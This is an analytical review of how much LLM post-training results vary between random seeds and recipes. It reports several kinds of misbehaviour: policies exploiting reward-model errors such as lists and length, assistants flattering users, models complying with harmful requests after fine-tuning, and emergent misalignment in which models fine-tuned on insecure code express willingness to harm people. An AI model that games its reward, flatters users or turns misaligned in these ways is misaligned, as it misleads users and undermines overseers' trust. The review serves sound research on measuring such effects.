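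The highest-scoring response is often good, but it is also more likely than average to be one that the reward model overrates. Another reward model makes different errors, so it tends to give that response a lower score.

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times, and the policy gradually moves away from the kind of text labellers compared. Reward models that agreed on the original pairs can score the new text differently. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked this on TL;DR by sampling five summaries per validation prompt every 2,000 training steps and measuring how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

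Flattery could vary between seeds in the same way if the preference data don't determine how much to reward it. One seed might produce a reward model that gives a slight bonus for agreement, while another produces one that gives a slight penalty. The two could have nearly the same validation accuracy, but reinforcement learning could amplify the difference until a model trained with the first often flatters users and a model trained with the second often corrects them.

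Reward models can disagree without changing the flattery rate. If two models pick different responses on 240 of 400 prompts, 30 of those changes might replace flattery with candour and another 30 might do the reverse, leaving the rate unchanged. Readers therefore can't calculate σ_run for flattery from the agreement figures.

Average ability can also be similar under quite different reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most questions in their benchmark test whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. When the reward model and the policy had compatible origins and training prompts, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar average ability on nine tasks. These reward models differed in data and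 hyperparameters as well as seed, and an average over nine tasks could easily hide a change in one behaviour such as flattery.

Malik and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. Benchmark scores are therefore useful for telling good reward models from bad ones, but they don't help distinguish models with the same accuracy. The published scores also can't be used to estimate seed variation, because they include only the best result across seeds and hyperparameters for each combination of base model and data.

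### Ten reward heads on one model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They describe the models as independently trained, but the ten share almost all their weights. The researchers first trained one reward model, built on Google's Gemma-2B-it, until its loss reached 0.3. They then attached nine more reward heads and trained only the ten heads, which have 2,048 weights each.

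Banerjee and colleagues tested the heads on four sets of preference pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. For each preferred response, they calculated the variance of its score across the ten heads. These variances ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on every set. Raw scores include C(x), so the heads could differ only by a constant for each prompt. They therefore also calculated the variance of the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, which would be zero if constants were the only difference. It was substantial, so the heads differ by more than constants, but they show the distribution of this variance only in a plot and don't give an average.

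Whether the variance is large depends on the size of a typical margin. If every pair has the same margin, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a margin of about 1. If margins vary, the same average loss requires a larger average margin. The average margin is therefore at least about 1, though this bound applies only to the training pairs at the end of the first stage.

A raw variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, twice a margin of 1. How much this matters depends on how much of the variance comes from a constant that each head adds to both responses' scores, which can't be determined from the raw figures. If none of it does, the margin has a standard deviation of about 2.8 across heads, and about 36% of heads would reverse a pair whose average margin is 1. If 90% of it does, the margin's standard deviation is about 0.9, and about 13% of heads would reverse the pair.

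Ten complete retrainings might differ by more or by less than these heads. The heads share every earlier layer, which removes most of the variation that full retraining would produce. But some of their disagreement may be randomness from their starting weights that longer training would have removed. One combined loss trained all the heads on the same batches, so apart from the original head's extra training, they differed only in those starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 steps, the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.02, which is about the size of the random starting values that common software defaults give such a layer.

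### What reruns from one pretrained model miss

An academic group can rarely afford to pretrain a language model, so its reruns normally leave out the variation from pretraining. The T5 scores allow a rough estimate of how much is left out. In the TL;DR example with 64 summaries, a pick lost 0.25 points when the second reward model differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 0.53 points when it also differed in pretraining seed. If scores are roughly normal with a similar spread in each model, these losses are proportional to the seed variance that causes them. Fine-tuning would then account for about 47% of the seed variance, and reruns from one pretrained model would capture only about two-thirds of the full standard deviation. The same calculation gives a fine-tuning share of 27% for the smallest TL;DR models and 59% for the largest Helpfulness models. Measuring even the fine-tuning part requires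 training both new reward models and new policies, so a group has to divide its budget between the two.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this design on current models. The closest recent evidence compares different base models instead of different seeds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data with identical hyperparameters. They then asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each reward model rank every token in its vocabulary as an answer. All the answers are to the same prompt, so C(x) doesn't affect the ranking.

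The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma model did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. In training on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early and then levelled off without closing. With a second dataset, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much data.

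Christian and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so these training experiments don't measure seed variation. But they found the same broad difference in ten existing reward models from several developers, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the gap between them may be much larger than the gap between two pretraining seeds of one model.

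A base model's influence cancels out of a comparison between two arms if it is the same in both. If the group's base model raises flattery by 5 points in each arm, subtracting one arm from the other removes the 5 points. The influence does not cancel when the effect of the data depends on the base model. Christian and colleagues saw something like this when training on the same preferences raised the Gemma reward model's scores for words about achievement and the Llama reward model's scores for words about relationships. Similarly, relabelling might reduce flattery by 10 points on one base model and by 2 on another, and the group would not discover this however many times it reran its experiment on the first.

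Testing a second base model is harder than swapping the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if the reward model scored very well on benchmarks. The flattery group would therefore have to change the base model for both the policy and the reward model, then repeat both arms. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained T5 models, which allow a cleaner test of pretraining seeds but are small and old by current standards.

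### Averaging reward models

If the errors of different reward models are partly random, averaging several models should reduce them. An ensemble scores each response with every model and combines the scores, for example by taking their mean or median. The free constant causes trouble here. A mean of several constants is just another constant, but a median could compare one model's score for one response with another model's score for the next, so differences between their constants would distort the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss:

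0.01 × [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

This pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero and so fixes the constant.

They built ensembles of five reward models. In a fine-tuning ensemble all five shared one pretrained model, while in a pretraining ensemble each came from a different one. If V_pre and V_ft are the variances due to the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and V_shared represents errors that all models have in common, the errors of the two ensembles' mean scores are roughly

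- fine-tuning ensemble: V_shared + V_pre + V_ft/5
- pretraining ensemble: V_shared + (V_pre + V_ft)/5

A fine-tuning ensemble should therefore give only a fraction of a pretraining ensemble's benefit, close to fine-tuning's share of the seed variance. The next table compares the shares estimated from the score losses with the ensembles' best-of-n improvements over single reward models, as scored by a larger T5 reward model.

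| Task and size | Estimated fine-tuning share of seed variance | Fine-tuning ensemble's gain as a share of the pretraining ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 27% | 21% |
| TL;DR, large | 29% | 23% |
| TL;DR, XL | 47% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, base | 36% | 38% |
| Helpfulness, large | 48% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 59% | 60% |

The match is close for such a simple model, which suggests that ensembles work largely by averaging out seed variation. The practical gains were modest. On TL;DR at XL size, the summary chosen with a single reward model beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% for a pretraining ensemble.

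Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning. With the weakest KL penalty on TL;DR, policies trained with large-size reward models scored an average of 1.43 with a single model, 1.56 with a fine-tuning ensemble and 2.04 with a pretraining ensemble. At XL size the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so the pretraining ensemble had almost no advantage over the fine-tuning ensemble, which takes less compute to train. The scores came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Separate evaluation with Google's PaLM-2 showed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

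Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement between their ten heads to make the policy more cautious, multiplying the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. A larger reward model scored 29% of the ordinary policies below the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the weighted penalty. But variances above 3 also make the penalty several times stronger overall, which alone would keep policies close to the starting model. The variance is also computed from raw scores, so part of the extra caution may reflect the arbitrary constants.

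Weight averaging takes less compute to run than an ensemble because it produces a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, the hyperparameters and sometimes the fine-tuning checkpoint they started from, and then averaged their weights. In the paper's theory, if a run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p, that feature's contribution to the reward is proportional to p when the models' scores are averaged and to p² when their weights are averaged. The p² factor is 0.81 for a feature that 90% of runs learn but 0.04 for one that 20% learn, so weight averaging should more strongly suppress features that only a few runs happen to learn.

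The experiments broadly supported this. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels, averaging the weights of two models reduced memorisation of the wrong labels, while averaging their scores did not. On summarisation with clean labels, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the AI labeller that had also supplied the training preferences. But weight averaging works only for reward models that share a pretrained model, so it can't average out variation from pretraining.

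Neither method removes V_shared, and reinforcement learning can exploit shared errors just as it exploits individual ones. In the Helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained lists, and the same happened with three of the five members used alone. On TL;DR, summaries became about twice as long under the ensemble. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Weight averaging has the same weakness. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relies on summary length, the averaged model will too.

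Shared errors can come from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same dataset and found noticeable imbalances in superficial features of the responses in that data. The models often relied on such features more than people did. If the flattery group's original labels favour agreement, reward models from every seed may learn to reward it, and averaging them would not remove the error. Relabelling could fix it, and reruns could detect the improvement because an error common to all runs shifts the arm's average.

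## How much trained policies differ between runs

Two reward models trained on the same preferences can favour different responses, but the policies trained with them may still flatter users equally often. Researchers therefore have to train several policies with the same recipe to measure how much they vary. A few teams have done this, usually with two to five runs per recipe. Some found that scores hardly changed between runs, and one found an effect that changed sign.

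### Task scores that barely move

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to solve programming-contest problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed a set of tests and 0 if it failed any, so they needed no reward model. They made the tests stricter in six steps, from tests with very short inputs to the full set, and trained a separate policy at each step.

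On hard problems, policies trained with loose tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those trained with strict tests wrote more that gave wrong answers. This trade-off persisted across random seeds at both model sizes. The share of problems solved was nearly the same at all six levels of test strictness. That also suggests little variation between runs, since six separately trained policies would be unlikely to score so similarly if chance shifted each score by several points.

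The average solve rate can stay steady while results on individual problems change. Zheng and colleagues combined the weights of a loosely trained policy and a strictly trained one in different proportions. The solve rate stayed nearly flat over a wide range of proportions, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solvable at some proportions and not at others. Part of this variation is sampling noise, because each model had only ten attempts per problem.

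Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, provide indirect evidence of a small spread. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search tool. The two policies averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on seven tests and differed by at most 0.4 points on any one test. If σ_run for the average were 2 points, two runs would score within 0.1 points of each other only about 3% of the time. This comparison changes the starting model as well as the random draws, so it can't replace a set of reruns.

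### A task score that moves by eight points

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports the opposite result. The paper fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B on about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek in three separate runs, changing only the seed, which set the adapters' starting values and the order of the examples. In testing, each model always picked its most probable token.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
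|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length of reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 |

The average scores span 7.7 points. The largest difference the researchers had measured between single runs with different data or recipes was 6.3 points.

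Most of the low run's deficit comes from logic. The average weights mathematics, commonsense and logic equally, so a logic score about 20 points lower accounts for 6 or 7 points of the deficit. In the logic questions, the model labels a statement true, false or unknown, and the score averages the success rates for the three kinds of statement. In one arm, changing the seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead, and left the other two rates unchanged. A drop of that size lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall average by about 7.

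The low run may therefore reason about as well as the others but have a higher threshold for answering "true". Flattery could vary between runs for a similar reason. If an assistant is often close to the boundary between agreeing with a user and correcting them, a small shift in that boundary could change many of its responses.

The length of the reasoning varied between runs about as much as accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean compared with 6% for accuracy. The researchers describe length as stable, and it looks more stable than accuracy because fine-tuning cut the median from 1,010 words to about 150, while no intervention changed accuracy by much more than a rerun did. They also describe the language of the reasoning as stable, but it had little room to vary because the Greek share was already at its maximum.

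This noise also affects comparisons between datasets in the Greek study. The researchers scored their reasoning examples for signs of real problem-solving, such as backtracking, and kept the 15,607 highest-scoring ones. They predicted in advance that this set would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. Training on the selected set gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set and 69.5 for the full pool of 62,562 examples.

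Their conclusion that data selection does nothing is too strong. If σ_run is 4.4 points and each arm has one run, the 95% interval for that half-point difference extends about 12 points in each direction. The control removes the evidence for a benefit from selection, but it can't rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

The one effect on accuracy that did survive was a drop in arms that went through a second training phase, which added about 59,000 ordinary conversational examples. By the end of the project, the nine arms with this phase averaged 66.7, compared with 73.6 for the six trained only on reasoning examples. The researchers regrouped the 15 scores in every possible way to see how often chance would produce such a large gap. About four of the 5,005 possible groupings did, for a p-value of 0.0008. This test treats each trained model as one observation, so it supports a claim about the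 training recipe.

But the arms also used different versions of the training data, which weren't balanced between the two groups. Regrouping only within versions leaves 16 possible arrangements, and the observed one ranks second, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The effect is probably real for this Qwen model, but a balanced set of new runs would be more convincing. The order was reversed with OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, although that comparison had only one run per arm.

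### Compliance with harmful requests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies between runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds per model and dataset pair. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests and had another model judge how many the fine-tuned model fulfilled.

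In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Sampling error from the limited number of prompts could explain part of that range. If five equally compliant models each answered their own random sample of 440 prompts, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points. The highest and lowest scores would typically differ by 4.6 points, and a 9-point gap would appear about 1% of the time.

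The 1% figure doesn't take into account that the 9-point gap was the widest among 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and sampling temperature (which controls how random the responses are). If the combinations were independent and there were no real difference between runs, at least one combination would show a gap that wide nearly 40% of the time.

However, all five models answered the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out. If prompt difficulty accounts for half of the variance, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and a 9-point gap becomes very unlikely even in 40 attempts, so some of the variation is probably real. A range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, including evaluation noise. The typical condition will have varied less, because this one was picked for being extreme.

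Fraser and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned model five times at the higher temperature, and its scores varied enough that the luck of a single evaluation could have changed a researcher's interpretation. Testing at temperature zero removes the randomness from sampling, but not the kind of test noise that Jordan found among image classifiers.

The main findings did not depend on the seed. Fine-tuning raised compliance well above the original model's level for every pairing of model and dataset. In a further experiment, also with five seeds, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, and compliance was much lower than after training on the human answers. Llama models also fulfilled slightly more requests on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one run could have found the opposite.

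### An effect that changes sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides, and they wanted its decisions to depend on that reasoning. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely.

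The study compared two rewards. The accuracy reward was given for correct decisions. The faithfulness reward was 30% higher for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision.

To measure the result, they cut the model's reasoning off halfway and recorded how often its decision changed, then repeated the test with neutral filler text in place of the reasoning. The original model's decisions changed 27.7% of the time with half the reasoning and 40.3% of the time with filler. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means the content of the reasoning helped preserve the decision. After training with three seeds per reward, the gaps were as follows.

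| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Faithfulness | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

The faithfulness reward comes out 5.6 points ahead. The standard error of that difference is

√(9.1²/3 + 2.4²/3) ≈ 5.4 points

so the t-statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.0. With three runs per arm, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time.

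Yet all six gaps were statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested them individually, with p-values of 0.02 or less. Each test treats a test example as one observation, so its result applies only to the saved model it tested. The accuracy reward produced one model with a negative gap and two with positive gaps. The lowest and highest of the three differ by 18 points, or roughly six standard errors, so the limited number of test examples can't explain the disagreement. Of the nine ways to pick one run from each arm, the faithfulness reward is ahead in six, behind in two and tied in one.

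GRPO may help preserve differences between runs. If every sampled response to a prompt leads to the same decision, all the rewards are equal and the update for that prompt is zero, even when the decision is wrong. A run that becomes confident in a mistake early would then stop receiving corrections for it. Mendi and Bent observed these zero updates but did not test whether they cause the variation between seeds.

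### Opinions after a complete rerun

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, reran every post-training stage with new seeds. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey answers that mixed the majority views of US Democrats and Republicans in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100% Democratic. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The score is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority divided by the number that match either party's majority.

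For each recipe, they calculated the standard deviation of this score across three seeds at each of the eleven mixtures, then took the root mean square of the eleven values. The results below are in percentage points.

| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Supervised, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervised, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
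| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

These spreads are small compared with the effect of the data. In the supervised arm, raising the share of Democratic answers in training from 40% to 60% raised Llama's score from 26% to 72%. Two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 6 points, so almost any single pair of runs would have revealed a 46-point effect. In every seed, the models' answers were more imbalanced than their training data.

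On Qwen and OLMo, adding GRPO after supervised training gave much more variable results than adding DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from responses that the policy samples at random. On Llama, results varied about equally with the two methods, so the difference may not hold for models in general.

The averages in the table may hide larger variation at particular mixtures. A figure of 4.2 could in principle come from a standard deviation of 14 points at one mixture and none at the other ten. The multi-stage results for the eleven mixtures are also not fully independent, because for each seed all eleven final-stage runs started from the same earlier checkpoint. A preference that is steady across seeds can still depend on how it is tested. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually changed direction.

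### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original 2025 demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models.

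They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, and planned to run each fine-tuning with two seeds. Each trained model wrote three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model more misaligned than secure code did.

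| Model | Parameters | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |
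| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 (p = 0.287) | 0.18 (p = 0.387) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 (p = 0.289) | 0.24 (p = 0.376) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | 0.28 (p = 0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 (p = 0.732) | 0.35 (p = 0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 (p = 0.853) | no result |

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 models and call misalignment consistent when it is significant with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met that standard. Three more models showed significant misalignment with only one of their two seeds, and they count six as showing none. The twelfth model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed. The paper's summary table includes it among the models without an effect, so the table has seven such models and the text has six. Misalignment was therefore consistent in 2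 of the 12 models, or 2 of the 11 that had two seeds. The abstract gives the smallest model as 8 billion parameters, but the experiment included one with 4 billion.

### Why "significant on one seed only" says little

The three inconsistent models don't establish that emergent misalignment depends on the seed, because a significant result on only one of two seeds can be the most likely outcome even when the seeds don't differ. Suppose the true effect is 1.0 with both seeds and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5. Each test then has roughly a 50% chance of reaching significance, so exactly one of the two would reach it about half the time, while both would about a quarter of the time and neither would about a quarter of the time.

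To show that seeds differ, a researcher has to compare the two effects directly. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors estimated from the effects and p-values are about 1.1 and 0.9. The two effects differ by 0.95, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference could easily be noise. The same calculation gives differences of about 1.5 standard errors for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base, if each model's two measurements were equally precise. None of the three models shows a clear difference between seeds.

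The best evidence of a seed difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper counts as a model without misalignment. Its effects in the two seeds, 0.33 and −0.37, differ by about 2.8 standard errors, and the negative one is significant in the wrong direction. This is only moderately strong evidence, because a difference this large is more likely to appear by chance among eleven models than in a single one.

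The label "consistent" partly reflects how precisely each effect was measured. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had average effects of 1.5 and 1.8, both larger than the 1.1 for Qwen3-235B, the smaller of the two models labeled consistent.

Precision seems to have varied a great deal. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 completions per model, the standard error of an effect can't exceed about 0.26. The standard error of about 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would require fewer than about 45 usable scores for at least one of the two models. This may be because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded some completions that involved code. If so, an effect could be missing in one seed only because too few completions remained to detect it.

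Their tests also treat completions as the unit of observation, so each p-value supports only a claim about two checkpoints, that this insecure model is more misaligned than that secure one. A claim about insecure code in general has to be tested with runs as the unit, and each model has at most two pairs of runs. With two pairs, a t-test reaches the 5% level only if the average difference is more than 12.7 standard errors from zero. Qwen3-235B has a p-value of 0.054, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has one of 0.11 despite its much larger effects. The misalignment in these models may well be reliable, but two pairs give a very poor estimate of how much the difference varies between runs.

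A stronger intervention gave more uniform results. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became significantly more misaligned. The test sentences deal with harm and safety, so they are much closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

### Early stopping and a lower learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned, they selected the latest checkpoint at which the insecure model wasn't significantly more misaligned than the secure one. On average, these checkpoints had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the models mostly learn the task first and become misaligned later, so stopping early avoids the misalignment.

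The timing of the last safe checkpoint varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. The seeds differed more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. By its last safe checkpoint, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the task with seed 200 but none of it with seed 100. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 100% with one seed and 6% with the other. The paper treats these as two patterns of learning, but both occurred within the same model, so the seed may help determine which one appears.

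"Safe" here means only that a test failed to find significant misalignment. More checkpoints will pass a noisy test, and choosing the latest one that passes favours those that passed by luck. Early-stopped models therefore need a new test, ideally with different kinds of prompts. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the checkpoints needed for early stopping, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of its default. The misalignment effect shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. The p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵, but this test also treats completions as the unit of analysis, so it supports only a claim about the checkpoints tested.

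### Bell curve or occasional bad runs

The standard deviation summarizes runs well when they scatter around their mean in a bell curve, but it can mislead if most runs land close together and a few fail badly. The Greek study reports a suspected case of this, based on two runs that scored almost the same and a third that scored far lower.

Three draws from a bell curve would be that lopsided about 4% of the time. The data-selection experiment supports the same conclusion. Its three models scored within half a point of each other, which would happen less than 1% of the time if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4. However, those models appear to have gone through the second training phase, and results from that recipe may just vary less from run to run.

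Other studies provide weaker evidence of occasional bad runs. One of the three mathematics models in *Projected Distillation* scored far below the other two, which also looks like one bad run, but about a quarter of three-run samples from a normal distribution would be at least as lopsided. The accuracies of the runs in *Why2Speak* are fairly evenly spaced, so none stands out as bad. Many of the GPT-2 policies that Banerjee and colleagues trained with ordinary PPO ended up worse than their starting model, but a wide normal distribution could produce the same share of failures. Occasional bad runs are therefore plausible in some recipes, but three runs are too few to confirm them.

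Small studies often miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails, 73% of three-run studies will have no failed runs and will probably report a small σ_run. The other 27% will have at least one and report a large σ_run for the same recipe.

Bad runs alone could also explain the flattery result. Suppose that training on either the original or the relabelled data normally produces an assistant that flatters 30% of the time, but one run in three goes wrong and reaches 40%. In about 22% of experiments, the original run would go wrong and the relabelled run would not, which would produce the group's 10-point fall even though relabelling had no effect.

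Other measurements can help identify a bad run. The low-scoring Greek run left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, which suggests that something besides its reasoning had changed. The group should still keep such a run in its results, because a tendency to produce bad runs is a property of the recipe.

### What has been stable, and what remains unmeasured

Reruns have mostly given similar results where training had a large effect. Every seed produced models that reasoned in Greek, exaggerated the political balance of their data or complied with more harmful requests than before. Results differed between seeds for smaller effects, such as which reward makes decisions depend more on reasoning. They also differed for measures that depend on a threshold or a habit, including the Greek logic score and the use of the requested answer format. A 10-point change in flattery is a moderate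 effect, and flattery may well depend on a threshold, so the group's measure may not be one of the stable ones.

None of these studies measured variation in the full process the group used, in which each run trains a new reward model on preferences and then a new policy against it. The Greek seed experiment, Fraser and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein used supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Mendi and Bent used reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. Liu and colleagues reran several stages, but their pipeline has no reward-model stage. The experiments with reward models that differed only by seed used policies based on T5 and GPT-2, which are far smaller and older than current assistants. The largest model in any of these seed comparisons, with 671 billion parameters, had two runs per arm, each about 40 training steps long.

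The missing component could be large. If differences between reward models alone produce a standard deviation of 3 points in the flattery rate, and reinforcement learning independently produces one of 4 points, the full process has a σ_run of 5 points, but a group that reruns only the reinforcement learning would measure 4 points.

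## How hyperparameters and run selection imitate a data effect

Reruns average out random differences between runs, but they don't remove a difference that all the runs in an arm share. Such a difference can come from hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, or from training several models and reporting only the best one.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

The flattery group would probably train on the relabelled data with its old hyperparameters. Whoever wrote the recipe chose those settings because they worked on the original data. They may suit the relabelled data less well, which would make the comparison unfair even though only the data changed.

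Some settings can't stay the same when the dataset changes size. Suppose the group deletes 10,000 doubtful pairs from its 50,000 preference pairs instead of relabelling them. With 100 pairs per batch, one epoch (a full pass through the data) now takes 400 steps instead of 500, so the group can't keep both the number of epochs and the number of steps the same. This matters because preference tuning can go on too long. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, treats dataset size as a hyperparameter of preference tuning because stopping early improved the results.

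The best learning rate can change too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that an earlier model in the same series needed much higher learning rates than a published recipe for Llama 3.1 used. Both the base model and the data differed, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of changing the data.

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and measured how much such settings matter. The scores below are for reward models that all started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B and were trained on the same preferences.

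| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The scores span almost 14 points even though the data never changed. A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates, but every extra epoch hurt at the highest rate.

The measured benefit of changing the dataset also depended on the settings. At the middle learning rate, a dataset from Skywork beat the original preferences by 5.6 points after one epoch, 3.2 after two and 4.2 after three. Some of that variation may be noise, since reward models with identical listed settings differed by up to about a point. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments show the same problem in behaviour. Training on the same insecure code produced less misalignment with early stopping or a lower learning rate.

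The starting model also affects the score. With both preference datasets combined, the best reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9. Starting from Tülu 3's supervised version of that base model gave 68.2, and Meta's Instruct version gave 72.8. A group that changes its starting model and its data at the same time could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Sharper rewards act like a weaker KL penalty

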